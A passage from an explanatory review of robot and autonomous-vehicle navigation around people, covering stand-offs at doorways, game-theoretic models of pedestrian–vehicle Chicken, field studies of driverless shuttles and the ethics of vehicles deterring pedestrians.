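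Trautman answers that observations eventually override the assumption. If a person keeps coming, the forecast that they will give way becomes less and less likely, and the robot goes round them. Trautman reports seeing this in the cafeteria but did not measure how often it worked.

A robot may not find out in time whether an approaching person will make room for it. Suppose it is moving at 0.3 metres per second and someone 4 metres away is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. They will meet in about 2.4 seconds. The robot needs about 1.7 seconds to move half a metre to the side, even if it can turn instantly, so it has only 0.7 seconds to recognise that the person won't make room. After that, it can still stop, but stopping won't prevent a collision with someone who hasn't seen it.

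Even a few inattentive people greatly increase the risk. In the corridor, assuming that people would cooperate reduced the calculated chance of a clash from 23% to 0.3%. If neither person has noticed the robot in one encounter out of ten, the real average is about 2.6%, nearly nine times what the software calculates. A robot that accepts a risk of up to 4% would still be right to go, but one that accepts only 0.4% would go when it should have waited.

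Someone with a walking frame may be willing to make room but unable to do it quickly, and for the first second or two their movement looks the same as a refusal. The robot doesn't need to know which it is, because it should give way early in both cases.

People can also block a robot on purpose. During one cafeteria run, a robot stopped because a customer was standing in front of it, then began turning on the spot to look for a way out. The customer realized what it was doing and kept moving into its way, which the team called the "robot dance". This was harmless, but predicting cooperation would not have got the robot past someone who enjoyed blocking it.

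Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, argued that planners that model people and the robot independently are prone to both overcaution and overaggression because they misjudge how willing people are to make room, as the robot at the doorway did in the earlier example. The paper also describes a related mistake, in which a planner works out the free space from where people are standing now and may pick a gap that someone is already walking into.

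The same paper criticises the earlier method's interaction term for using the same α and *h* for everybody. Its replacement measures each person's *flexibility*, or willingness to compromise, by the spread of their own forecast. When someone's movements clearly point one way, the forecast is narrow and the robot plans for them to make less room than it would if the forecast were wide.

I doubt that the width of a person's forecast is a good measure of their willingness to step aside. Someone who wanders unpredictably while reading a phone has a wide forecast, but may be the least likely to step aside. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) call their own model of flexibility "impoverished" and point out that it treats passing on the left and on the right as equally acceptable, although people usually prefer one side.

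### The cost of considering everyone together

Joint planning requires far more computation than forecasting each person separately, because the number of combinations multiplies with each person and each time step. Trautman estimates that covering the possibilities by random sampling takes roughly 2^(2nT) samples for n people and T time steps. With 5 people and 10 steps, that is 2^100, or about 10^30 samples.

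In the cafeteria, the software accounted for only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, even when 30 were in the room. This let it replan about ten times a second, which Trautman considered the slowest safe rate. But because it ignored everyone else, it could predict that someone would step into a space another person already occupied.

The 2017 paper reduces the problem by treating each family of similar paths as one option. The planner then mainly has to choose whether the robot and each person pass on the left or the right, which gives 2 to the power of *n* combinations for *n* people, or 32 for five. A later version by Trautman and Patel took about 0.2 seconds to replan on a laptop, which is fast for a joint planner but half the rate that Trautman had thought necessary in the cafeteria. This version also reduced computation by modelling how each person interacts with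 the robot but not how people interact with one another.

### Learning from crowds

A hand-written formula for how people avoid each other is bound to be crude. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) replaces it with a model learned from recordings of pedestrians. The model divides the area around each person into a grid, counts the people in each square, and learns how these counts and the person's destination affect that person's speed and direction. It predicted recorded paths better than an earlier method over longer periods. But the recordings contained no robots, and people may not make room for a machine as they do for each other.

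Other planners learn by trial and error in simulated crowds. Trautman and Patel tested one from 2019, socially aware reinforcement learning (SARL), on the Zurich recordings. They removed one pedestrian at a time and ran each planner on that pedestrian's trip, so there was always at least one way through. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within 21 centimetres of someone, the closest any two people in the recordings had passed. Over 181 trips of about 10 metres, SARL was unsafe in 17% of runs and their own joint planner in 5%. A widely used reactive planner was unsafe in 24%, and in nearly half of its runs its path was more than 25% longer than the pedestrian's.

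SARL's behaviour depended heavily on the crowd it had trained in. When Trautman and Patel retrained it in a dense simulated corridor, it made detours of more than 25% in 71% of runs, and its longest path was nearly 24 times as long as the pedestrian's. After training in a sparse corridor, it came too close to people in 21% of runs. Learning had not removed the trade-off between caution and boldness. The choice of training crowd affected that balance in much the same way as the weight given to a clash in the threshold rule.

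SARL's developers had reported no collisions in their own simulations. Trautman and Patel attribute the difference to simulated people who yield too readily, which lets an overly aggressive robot score well. Recordings have the opposite fault, because the people in them cannot react to the robot. Trautman and Patel therefore suggest using such tests to rule planners out, not to show that they work.

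They had not tried their own planner with real people. SARL's developers had demonstrated theirs in a small crowd but gave no performance figures. These results are too old to show what current learned planners can do, but they show why a low collision rate in simulation is weak evidence that a robot can get through a real crowd without pushing people aside.

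## Stand-offs in which both wait or dodge the same way

Two people who meet head-on in a corridor can pass if both move to their own right or both move to their own left. A planner that forecasts both paths together may rate these two solutions as equally good, which leaves it unable to tell which one the other person intends. If both pick a side at random, they end up face to face again half the time.

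### Two polite agents at a door

Suppose two robots reach a narrow door from opposite sides at the same time. Both follow the rule of stopping if the other was just moving and going if it was standing still.

| Time step | What each robot has just seen | What each robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody at the door | Moves towards it |
| 2 | The other moving | Stops |
| 3 | The other standing still | Starts |
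| 4 | The other moving | Stops |

Step 4 is the same as step 2, so the robots will keep starting and stopping for as long as their timing matches. This is called livelock. If each robot instead had to wait until the other had gone through, both would stop at step 2 and stay there, in deadlock.

Better prediction does not end the stand-off. Even if each robot correctly predicts that the other will wait if it goes and go if it waits, either could go first, and they have no reason to prefer either order. If both make the same calculation from the same facts, they will both go or both wait.

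Chandra and colleagues trace deadlock and oscillation at doorways to symmetry between the robots' movements. They measure this symmetry by the angle between the line joining two robots and the direction of their relative movement. Suppose two robots are each 2 metres from a point where their paths cross at right angles, both moving at 1 metre per second. The angle is zero, and they will arrive together. If one speeds up to 1.2 metres per second, the angle rises to about 5 degrees and that robot arrives a third of a second sooner. This small difference can settle which robot goes first, if the other notices it and doesn't speed up too.

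### Rules, random delays and plans

The simplest remedy is a fixed priority rule, such as letting whoever is nearer the door go first. Both parties have to know the rule, accept it and apply it to the same facts. If two robots are 2.0 and 2.1 metres from the door, and each can misjudge a distance by 20 centimetres, each may conclude that it is nearer. Ranking the robots by number avoids such ties, but the lowest-ranked robot may wait a long time. Chandra and colleagues describe this problem in planners that work out robots' paths one after another, which are fast but leave robots late in the order waiting too long.

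A random delay can break the stand-off without any agreement about who has priority. Each party waits for a random time, and whoever starts first goes through the door, as long as the other notices before starting too. If noticing takes half a second and both pick delays of between 0 and 2 seconds, they start too close together 44% of the time and have to try again. With delays of up to 8 seconds, this falls to 12%, but the first to move waits 2.7 seconds on average instead of 0.7. A person who meets a robot in the middle of a long delay also can't tell whether it is giving way, about to start or broken.

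A third approach is to prevent stand-offs by having a central planner give every robot a path and a timetable, so that no two robots need the same spot at once. This requires a map, control over every party and robots that keep to schedule. The calculation can also grow quickly as robots are added. If each robot on a grid can stay put or move in four directions, two robots have 25 joint moves at each step and ten robots have nearly 10 million. Practical planners avoid checking most of these, but they still can't schedule a person walking through the warehouse.

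Control software can also learn to handle stand-offs by trial and error. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* compared learned controllers with rule-based methods in simulated warehouses. The learned controllers did better in complex, congested layouts. Where robots had room to move, the rule-based methods remained competitive and needed less computing.

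Other systems let a stand-off happen and then change the plan. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), robots normally steer with a learned controller. The software declares a deadlock if a robot and its neighbour are both slow and the neighbour is making no headway, if a robot takes too long to reach its next waypoint, or if two robots are about to collide. The waypoint test is useful against livelock, because two robots that keep dodging each other may never be slow enough to trigger the first test. After declaring a deadlock, the software plans short, coordinated paths for the robots involved, which then return to normal steering. On benchmarks with many robots, this raised the task completion rate from marginal to nearly 100%.

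*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (Zhang, Faris and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect stalls from forces instead. Robot arms place blocks on a shared table, and virtual springs pull each arm towards its goal and push it away from the other arms. An arm counts as stalled when the sizes of these forces add up to over 4 newtons more than the net force. For example, a pull of 20 newtons against an equal and opposite push gives a total of 40 newtons but a net force of zero, so the arm is stalled.

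The software then gives one of the stalled arms priority. An arm qualifies if it is gripping or releasing a block close to another arm, or is within 6 centimetres of its target. Otherwise the software makes a weighted random draw, in which an arm that has already had priority *c* times has a weight of exp(−α × *c*). With α = 1, an arm that has had priority twice has a 12% chance of being chosen over one that has never had it. The chosen arm heads straight for its goal, avoiding people but not the other arms. The others suspend their tasks and keep out of its way.

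In one test with crossing paths, two arms without this procedure stalled after about 25 seconds and had not finished by 150 seconds. With it, they finished the task. The paper's summary also says that the probability of arms getting stuck fell from as much as 61.2% to zero, but the two figures are not comparable. The 61.2% is the calculated chance that straight paths cross when three arms are working, assuming every crossing causes a deadlock. The zero was observed in runs with two real arms and simulated runs with up to four.

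A stall detector also can't determine why a person is standing still. A woman in a doorway may be waiting for the robot to pass, or she may be talking to a friend. A new plan helps only if the robot has another route or she is willing to move.

### From a slight preference to a commitment

A robot can also avoid a stand-off by choosing a side early, while there is still room to pass. Turning early shows the person which side the robot has chosen. The choice is difficult when neither side is better.

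Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, use *nonlinear opinion dynamics*, a method that amplifies a slight preference until the robot commits. The robot's "opinion" is a number, *z*, which is positive if it prefers to pass on the left, negative if it prefers the right and zero if it is undecided. When the robot has no built-in preference and a person is walking straight towards it, the opinion changes over time according to this equation:

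dz/dt = −d × z + u × tanh(α × z)

The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero at a rate set by *d*. The second pushes it further in the direction it already leans. The parameter α sets how strongly the opinion reinforces itself, and *u* is the robot's *attention*, which rises as the person gets closer. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, which limits the push.

When *z* is small, tanh(α × *z*) is almost the same as α × *z*, so the equation reduces to d*z*/d*t* = (*u*α − *d*) × *z*. A slight preference then fades away if attention, *u*, is below the critical value *d*/α, and grows exponentially if it is above.

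In their head-on trials, Cathcart and colleagues set *d* to 0.5 and α to 0.1, which makes the critical value of attention 5. At an attention of 3, any preference fades. At 25, a preference of 0.01 for the left grows to 1 in about 2.3 seconds, and the robot is then aiming about three-quarters of its maximum angle away from the direct route. An opinion of exactly zero would stay at zero, but any sensor noise is enough to move it away from zero.

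The mathematics guarantees that the robot will make a choice, but the person may still make an incompatible one. The full equation therefore adds two terms inside the tanh, one for any built-in preference and one for the direction the person is heading. If the person veers towards the robot's left, the second term pushes the robot's opinion to the right, and the robot needs no other model of what people do.

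Cathcart and colleagues ran 90 trials in which a wheeled robot and a participant started about 6 metres apart and moved straight towards each other. They programmed the robot to prefer the left, the right or neither, and told the participant to walk straight, bear left or bear right. They tried each of the nine combinations five times with a maximum steering angle of 30 degrees and five times with 45.

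The robot with no preference broke the deadlock in every combination, and when the participant walked straight ahead, it went left about as often as right. A robot whose preference clashed with the participant's direction started the wrong way but soon switched. The larger steering angle generally left more space between robot and participant, but made the robot's path at least 4% longer on average. For each preference setting, the robot passed closest when the participant walked straight ahead, because it had to do all the avoiding.

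The participants in these trials already had instructions about which way to walk, so the trials don't reproduce the awkward dance in a corridor, where each person reacts to the other's last move. The robot also had plenty of warning, with about 3.4 seconds before the two would meet. By the paper's formula, its attention at 6.1 metres was rising towards about 134, far above the critical value of 5, so it could commit almost at once. At the same speeds, a robot that comes round a corner and finds someone 2 metres away has about 1.1 seconds.

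The designer still has to choose the parameters. *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (Hu, Nakamura and colleagues, 2023) derives how strongly opinions reinforce each other from each outcome's cost to each party. Attention depends on the *price of indecision*, which is the expected cost of staying undecided divided by the cost of the best choice, for the least favourable choices by the others. If staying undecided would cost 12 and the best choice 10, the ratio is 1.2 and attention rises. At a ratio of 1, a robot loses nothing by waiting and its attention fades.

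Hu and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with two cars approaching a toll station with two booths. While the booths were far away, both cars stayed undecided. They quickly formed preferences as the choice began to matter, about 7 seconds into the run for one car and 10 seconds for the other, and got through safely. In another run, the cars preferred different booths, and one cut in front of the other and forced it to take its less preferred booth, so breaking a deadlock does not ensure a fair result. The method also used both cars' opinions, whereas a robot facing a person would have to estimate the person's.

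### People and a robot at a doorway

Thomas (2019), in *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, describes two studies with Richard Vaughan of what happens when a person and a robot need the same doorway at once. In both studies, one party started 2 metres from the door and the other started 4 metres away on the far side, and whoever was nearer had right of way. Each study had 20 participants, who each made five round trips. The person had right of way on the outward journey and the robot had it on the return.

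On three of the five trips, the robot ran on its own and participants could react to it as they liked. They made the first of these trips before they knew what the study was about, and the last after a full explanation of how the robot worked. On one of the other two trips, the experimenter drove the robot by remote control, and on the other, participants had instructions about who should give way.

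In the first study, from 2018, the robot combined a priority rule with unequal delays. If its way was blocked, it backed up 15 centimetres, waited 2 seconds if it had right of way or 8 seconds if it did not, and then tried to go through. If the other party advanced during the wait, the robot retreated and turned aside.

Thomas and Vaughan first tested this between two robots. The robot with right of way went first in all 44 valid runs, though in four of them both robots retreated at the same time and needed a second attempt.

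With the same behaviour, the robot nearly always let a person go first when the person was nearer. But when the robot was nearer, people gave way in only 50.8% of the encounters in which they were free to choose. Five of the 20 participants never respected the robot's right of way, and five others always respected it until the last trip, when they knew how it worked. On average, it took 14.3 seconds for both to reach their destinations when the person gave way to the robot, and 19.6 seconds when the person did not. Thomas points out that people who go out of turn may still save themselves time.

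The robot resolved nearly every stand-off, but often by backing down. Anyone who learns that it retreats has little reason to wait and can exploit its yielding.

The contrast between 100% and 50.8% is a good reason not to assume that a method tested only between robots will work with people. Both robots followed the priority rule because they were programmed to, but the participants had never agreed to it. Numbered ranks, central timetables, the joint replanning of Wang and colleagues and the negotiated draw of Zhang and colleagues also require every party to take part. The arms in the Zhang study shared a table with people, but only the arms negotiated. Zhang and colleagues assumed that people would judge for themselves when to reach in, and did not study whether they became bolder or more hesitant. The toll-station method of Hu and colleagues has not been tested with people. Cathcart and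 colleagues did test theirs with a person walking towards the robot.

For the second doorway study, Thomas and Vaughan made the robot more insistent. It now worked out who had right of way before reaching the door, then either pulled over early to let the person through or sped up from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second to go first. It also used lights and chirps to signal what it was doing.

In *Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction* (Vaughan and Thomas, 2019), people gave way to the robot in 65.4% of the encounters in which they were free to choose. The paper concludes that people were more likely to respect the new robot's right of way than the other version's, but the evidence is weak. If the two versions had worked equally well, a difference this large would still occur about one time in eight. The calculation also appears to treat repeated encounters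 with the same participant as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Average ratings of the robot did not change significantly, but the comments became more polarised. One participant called the encounter "better than human" because there was no awkwardness about who should go first. Three said that a robot should never have right of way, compared with one in the first study. Some of the most negative comments came from people who had sometimes given way but felt that the robot had forced them to, even though it was taking its turn under the experimenters' rule. Errors and misunderstandings also spoiled 11 of the 200 encounters, up from five in the first study, mostly when the person and the robot both tried to go first.

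## The game of Chicken at a crossing

People can exploit a car that backs down at crossings, just as they can exploit a robot that backs down at doorways. Game theorists model such contests as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash.

### One choice each

In this game, the woman at the kerb and the driverless taxi each choose once, at the same moment, whether to yield or press on. Whoever yields loses *d* seconds, whatever the other does. Whoever presses on loses no time if the other yields, but if both press on they clash, which is as bad for each of them as losing *U* seconds.

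| | Taxi yields | Taxi presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Woman yields | Both lose *d* | She loses *d*, the taxi loses nothing |
| Woman presses on | She loses nothing, the taxi loses *d* | Both lose *U* |

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. When *U* is larger than *d*, the game has two simple equilibria: she goes and the taxi yields, or the reverse. Either would settle who goes first, but like the robots at the door, the two sides have no way to agree on one.

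In the third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If the taxi presses on with probability *q*, the woman loses *d* by yielding and *q* × *U* on average by pressing on. She has no reason to prefer either when

q × U = d, or q = d ÷ U

The same reasoning gives her a probability of *d*/*U* too. This is the earlier threshold of 4/*h*, with *d* replacing the 4-second delay and *U* replacing *h*. In equilibrium, each side is just unpredictable enough to keep the other at its threshold.

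With *d* = 2 and *U* = 100, each side presses on 2% of the time. Both yield in 96% of encounters, one goes first in about 4%, and they clash in 0.04%. With *U* = 3, each presses on 67% of the time, and they clash in 44% of encounters. As clashes become less severe, the main problem shifts from deadlock to frequent clashes. In both cases each side loses *d* seconds on average, the same as if it had always yielded.

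### A car that never refuses

If the woman knows that the taxi always yields, *q* is zero and she risks nothing by pressing on. The result is exploited yielding, in which the taxi loses *d* seconds to each person who arrives.

In theory, a tiny risk would be enough to hold her back. If being hit is as bad for her as losing a million seconds, a two-in-a-million chance of it cancels out a saving of 2 seconds. Pedestrians always face some such risk with human drivers, but a car that reliably stops removes it. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* describes the reasoning of Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor there, that drivers rarely want to run anyone down, but any one of them might be distracted, drunk or a sociopath.

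In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to conclude that pedestrians will be able to cross in front of driverless cars with impunity. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* adds the condition that the car must be able to see them and brake in time. Millard-Ball wrote that, for a passenger, the trip would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Such slow journeys might put people off driverless cars.

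Cities could respond by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and cracking down on jaywalking. Or they could give more streets to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge of shopping districts. In the mapping company HERE's article *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, Millard-Ball says the model is "certainly not a prediction", because several outcomes are possible.

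Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, compared driverless cars with human drivers in a model of a cyclist at a zebra crossing. Stopping is always the driverless car's best choice, so the cyclist always rides across in front of it. The human driver refuses to stop only 2.7% of the time, yet the cyclist yields to that driver 94% of the time. The payoffs are invented, but the result shows how much a small chance of refusal can affect the cyclist's choice.

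Michieli and Badia then introduced a fine of 15 points for crossing in front of the car, after which the cyclist yields and the car goes. The fine alone would not have changed the outcome, because it reduces the cyclist's payoff for crossing in front of a stopping car from 20 points to 5, which is still more than the 3 points the cyclist originally got for yielding when the car stopped. The outcome changes because they also raised the reward for yielding to at least 15 points and changed the car's payoffs so that stopping is no longer always its best choice.

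### Sequential Chicken

People and cars approaching a crossing usually have several chances to change speed. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as *Sequential Chicken*, a series of small games of Chicken. The two sides move along tracks divided into boxes, towards the point where their paths cross. At each turn, each side chooses whether to go slow and move one box or go fast and move two, and both choose at the same moment. They can't steer or stop, and they communicate only through their visible positions. A side loses time by going slow, and the two collide if both are in their last two boxes at once.

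The value of a position is what each side can expect if both play optimally from there. If the taxi is *y* boxes from the crossing point and the woman is *x* boxes away, the value *v*(*y*, *x*) is the equilibrium value of this game:

| | Woman goes slow | Woman goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi goes slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Taxi goes fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Every entry is a position closer to the crossing point. The software therefore starts with the positions where the encounter is over, because it knows their values, and works outwards. Once one side goes slow while the other goes fast, the tie is broken and the faster one passes first.

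A simplified version of the game shows how the odds change as the two sides get closer. Each side has ten chances to yield and loses 2 seconds each time it does. If only one yields, the other goes first and the encounter ends. If both do the same thing, they move one step closer. If they still do the same thing at the last chance, they clash and each loses 100 seconds.

Let *C* be the further loss each side expects if both make the same choice this time, and *s* the probability that each side yields. The average loss is 2 + *s* × *C* from yielding and (1 − *s*) × *C* from pressing on. These are equal when *s* = (*C* − 2) ÷ (2*C*). *C* is 100 at the last chance and 51 at the one before, and it keeps falling towards 2 at earlier chances.

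| Chances left | Probability that each side yields |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 1 | 49% |

Far from the crossing, both sides can safely keep going because they still have many chances to yield. As those chances run out, each side becomes more likely to yield. The probability that a side yields never rises above a half because neither side can stop, so if both slow down at the last chance, they still arrive together.

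In this example, one side gets through first in 99.2% of encounters and the two sides clash in the other 0.8%. When the game is played only once with the same payoffs, they clash in only 0.04% of encounters but both yield in 96%. Having more chances to choose removes the deadlock but leads to more clashes. The full model always leaves some chance that neither side yields, which Fox and colleagues concluded is unavoidable when position is the only signal.

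### When one side has more to lose

A collision would hurt the woman far more than the taxi. Soni and Fox report that in an unequal version of Sequential Chicken, the stronger party yields less and so wins more often. The formula for the single game implies the opposite. It sets the taxi's probability of pressing on at the level that leaves the woman indifferent between yielding and pressing on, so the more a collision would hurt her, the less often the taxi should press on.

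This is probably because the unequal players end up in a different equilibrium. *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, by Camara, Cosar and colleagues, explains how Sequential Chicken selects an equilibrium. The calculation starts from an equal mix of the candidate equilibria, and each side then repeatedly chooses its best reply to what the other has done so far.

Applying this to the single game shows how it favours the stronger side. Yielding delays each side by 2 seconds, but a clash counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds for the woman and only 100 for the taxi. She will therefore press on only if she puts the chance of the taxi pressing on below 0.2%, while the taxi will press on if it puts the chance of her doing so below 2%. At first both yield, so both estimates fall. The taxi's estimate drops below its threshold first, so the taxi starts to go. Her estimate then rises again, and she keeps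 yielding.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, point out that the same logic can make it rational to buy a heavy SUV, because other people give way to it. If those people then buy heavier vehicles too, the result is an arms race, which Camara and Fox suggest taxes could discourage. But a heavier vehicle has no better claim to the road, and a taxi that relied on its weight to make someone with an equal claim jump back would be bullying her.

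### A test with a real vehicle

In Soni and Fox's experiment, a small driverless vehicle chose its speed by playing Sequential Chicken, with *U* set to 100 seconds. Every half second, its software checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to meet. If they were, it chose between full speed and half speed at random, using the model's probabilities.

The participants knew that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first. To match the vehicle's low speed, they had to put one foot on each floor tile, which made them walk about 3.5 times slower than usual.

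The recordings contained 572 moments when the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these cases and the vehicle in 43%. To produce as many close contests as possible, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer whenever the pedestrian won and further away whenever the pedestrian lost, so these percentages don't show how often pedestrians would naturally go first.

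People hardly ever yielded when they were 4 metres from the crossing point, but nearly all had yielded by the time they reached it. The model matched this pattern best with *U* set to 3 seconds. The fit was worse in the last metre, where people almost always yielded but the model's probability of yielding was about a half. One likely reason is that real people can stop, which the model does not allow.

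The vehicle's very low speed, the safety operator on board and the rule that neither side should swerve all limit what the experiment can show about ordinary traffic. The operator made three emergency stops. All three participants said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would not have been so aggressive without that protection.

The 3-second figure also can't be a direct measure of how much pedestrians minded a clash. The fit assumes that both sides lose the same amount in a clash and know it, but the vehicle was using 100 seconds. In equilibrium, each side's odds of yielding depend on what the other stands to lose, so pedestrians who knew the vehicle's setting and played the equilibrium would have behaved as if *U* were 100.

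The experiment shows that the model can describe when people slow down for a vehicle that sometimes does not yield. It did not include a vehicle that always yielded, so we cannot tell how much time the vehicle saved by not yielding.

### What a clash costs in games and virtual reality

Earlier studies with the same model gave very different estimates of how much people want to avoid a crash. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), 16 people played the game in pairs on a board, choosing their speeds with numbered cards. They behaved as if a crash hardly mattered compared with losing time.

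In some rounds, the first player across won two chocolates, the second won one, and neither got any if they crashed. A player therefore lost one chocolate by yielding and two by crashing. In a single game with these payoffs, each player should press on half the time, so frequent crashes would be rational. The players did crash more often in these rounds than in rounds without chocolate.

In the study by Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 18 people played the game in pairs by walking on squares marked on a floor. They acted as if a crash were as bad as losing two-thirds of a turn, or a little over a second. The model explained most of their moves, and about 11% looked like random errors. But the players expected no injury and wanted to win, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would risk in front of a car.

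Virtual reality can make a collision seem more real without hurting anybody. In *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) had people walk across a virtual road as a car approached at 30 km/h. The car could slow to 15 km/h but never stopped. In the first experiment, 11 participants crossed before the car in only 6 of 55 encounters, usually after the first few trials had shown them how it drove. In another experiment, 6 participants faced a smaller vehicle that could slow to 4 km/h, and they crossed first in 30 of 88 encounters.

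Camara and colleagues calculated that participants cared 330 times as much about avoiding a crash as about saving 0.02 seconds. Taken literally, this means a crash was as bad to them as losing 6.6 seconds. But the same calculation gave time no value at all, which would make a crash infinitely worse than any delay, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too little data to distinguish the two results. Their earlier study, *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and Merat, 2019), had put the ratio at about 8, which would make a crash as bad as losing 0.16 seconds.

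These figures are too inconsistent to use in a real car. The crossing counts are more informative. People were cautious when a fast car might not slow down enough, and bolder when the car could slow to walking pace. Some also became bolder once they knew how the car behaved, as the theory of exploited yielding predicts.

### Do people take advantage of cautious shuttles?

The best-known field evidence comes from small driverless shuttles that ran in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, and stopped when somebody stepped in front of them. *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) classified 516 interactions from about 23 hours of video recorded in the two cities.

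| What the other road user did | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 225 |
| Crossed in front of it | 186 |
| Changed path | 63 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 37 |
| "Tested" it by stepping into its path, or out of it at the last moment | 5 |

Later papers often cite this study as evidence that people learn to exploit driverless vehicles. Soni and Fox cite it for the claim that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front of such a vehicle at any time. In their virtual-reality paper, Camara and colleagues write that some people learned within days that the shuttles would stop, and that someone deliberately stepped in front of one about once every three hours. However, five such tests in 23 hours is closer to one every four and a half hours. Madigan and colleagues also counted seven times as many people stopping to let a shuttle pass. At zebra crossings in Trikala,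 pedestrians stopped for the shuttle more often than expected, even though they had priority.

People had had time to learn, since filming in both cities began about four months after the service did. But the study did not track how anyone's behaviour changed, so it can't show whether they did learn.

The number of tests also probably understates how often people exploited the shuttle. Someone who calmly walks in front of a shuttle because it always stops would count among the 186 who crossed, along with people who would have crossed in front of any slow vehicle. To separate the two groups, researchers would need to film a human-driven shuttle on the same route.

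*Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles* analysed 83 encounters in 220 hours of video from Oslo, and also found that some road users took advantage of the shuttles' defensive driving. It warned that the shuttles' frequent hard stops could endanger passengers and lead to rear-end collisions, so too much caution can cause injuries as well as delays.

The field evidence shows that some people exploit vehicles that yield, but it shows nothing close to the complete standstill that the theory predicts. Most people may not want to hold up a shuttle full of passengers, or may not yet trust it to stop.

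### Is it acceptable to threaten people?

If a vehicle can deter people only by hitting them, Sequential Chicken requires it to accept an occasional collision. Camara and Fox call this "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution". They also point out that if someone died because of a deliberate programming decision, the death might legally count as premeditated.

A company that programmed its cars to drive on in two encounters out of a million would have chosen to hit people, unlike a driver who fails to brake because of a moment's inattention. That difference remains even if human drivers already pose a greater risk, as supporters of the model could argue. Such a small threat would also hardly work, because nobody could tell from experience that the car didn't always yield. The threat would have to be large enough for people to notice, which would make it more dangerous.

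Camara and Fox propose replacing the rare collision with a milder and more frequent penalty. They mention horns and jets of water, but they mainly suggest using the discomfort people feel when something comes too close. The anthropologist Edward Hall, whose work they draw on, put the outer edge of intimate space at 0.45 metres and of personal space at 1.2 metres. A vehicle that came uncomfortably close to people who pushed in front of it might discourage them from doing so without touching anyone.

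To deter someone from saving 2 seconds, the average penalty has to be worth at least 2 seconds. Discomfort equivalent to losing 10 seconds would have to follow in 20% of cases, and discomfort equivalent to losing 3 seconds in 67%. If people mind the discomfort less than losing 2 seconds, it won't deter them even if it happens every time. Soni and Fox suggest that their 3-second figure may partly reflect discomfort from closeness, in which case closeness might be just enough to deter people. Their experiment could not separate this discomfort from the fear of being hit.

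Coming close to a pedestrian is also safe only if the vehicle can still stop. Camara and Fox define a *trust zone* as the range of distances at which a pedestrian can no longer get out of the way in time but the vehicle can still brake. One example is a car 1.8 metres wide that reacts in half a second and brakes hard on a dry road, approaching a woman who walks at 1.4 metres per second.

| Speed of the car | Distance it needs to stop | Distance at which she can still get clear |
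|---|---|---|
| 5 metres per second | 4.3 metres | 6.4 metres |
| 10 metres per second | 12.3 metres | 12.9 metres |
| 15 metres per second | 23.9 metres | 19.3 metres |

At 5 metres per second, the car has about 2 metres in which it can alarm the pedestrian and still stop. At 10 metres per second it has about half a metre, and at 15 it has none, because the car becomes unable to stop before she runs out of time to get clear. Discomfort can therefore replace the threat of a collision only at low speeds, such as those of a delivery robot or a shuttle in a pedestrian area.

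Even then, the vehicle can't reliably tell who is exploiting it. Frightening people who haven't seen it or can't walk any faster would achieve nothing, but they may look just like people pushing in on purpose. Camara and Fox note that it is unclear whether deliberately imposing even small harms on the public is legal. It is much easier to defend a vehicle that takes its turn while people are still on the pavement but stops for anyone who steps out.

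## Planners that count on people to react

A vehicle that takes its turn relies on other people to let it. Some planners predict how a person would respond to each path the vehicle could take, then choose the one that brings about the most useful response. Most of this research concerns a driverless car and a human driver at a merge or a junction.

### Choosing a path for its effect

Cars that only predict where other drivers will go and stay out of their way tend to be defensive and hard to read, according to Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Their planner assumes that the driver will make the best reply to whatever the car does. If u_R is the car's planned steering and acceleration, u_H is the driver's, and x is the current position and speed of both cars, the planner solves one problem inside another:

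u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

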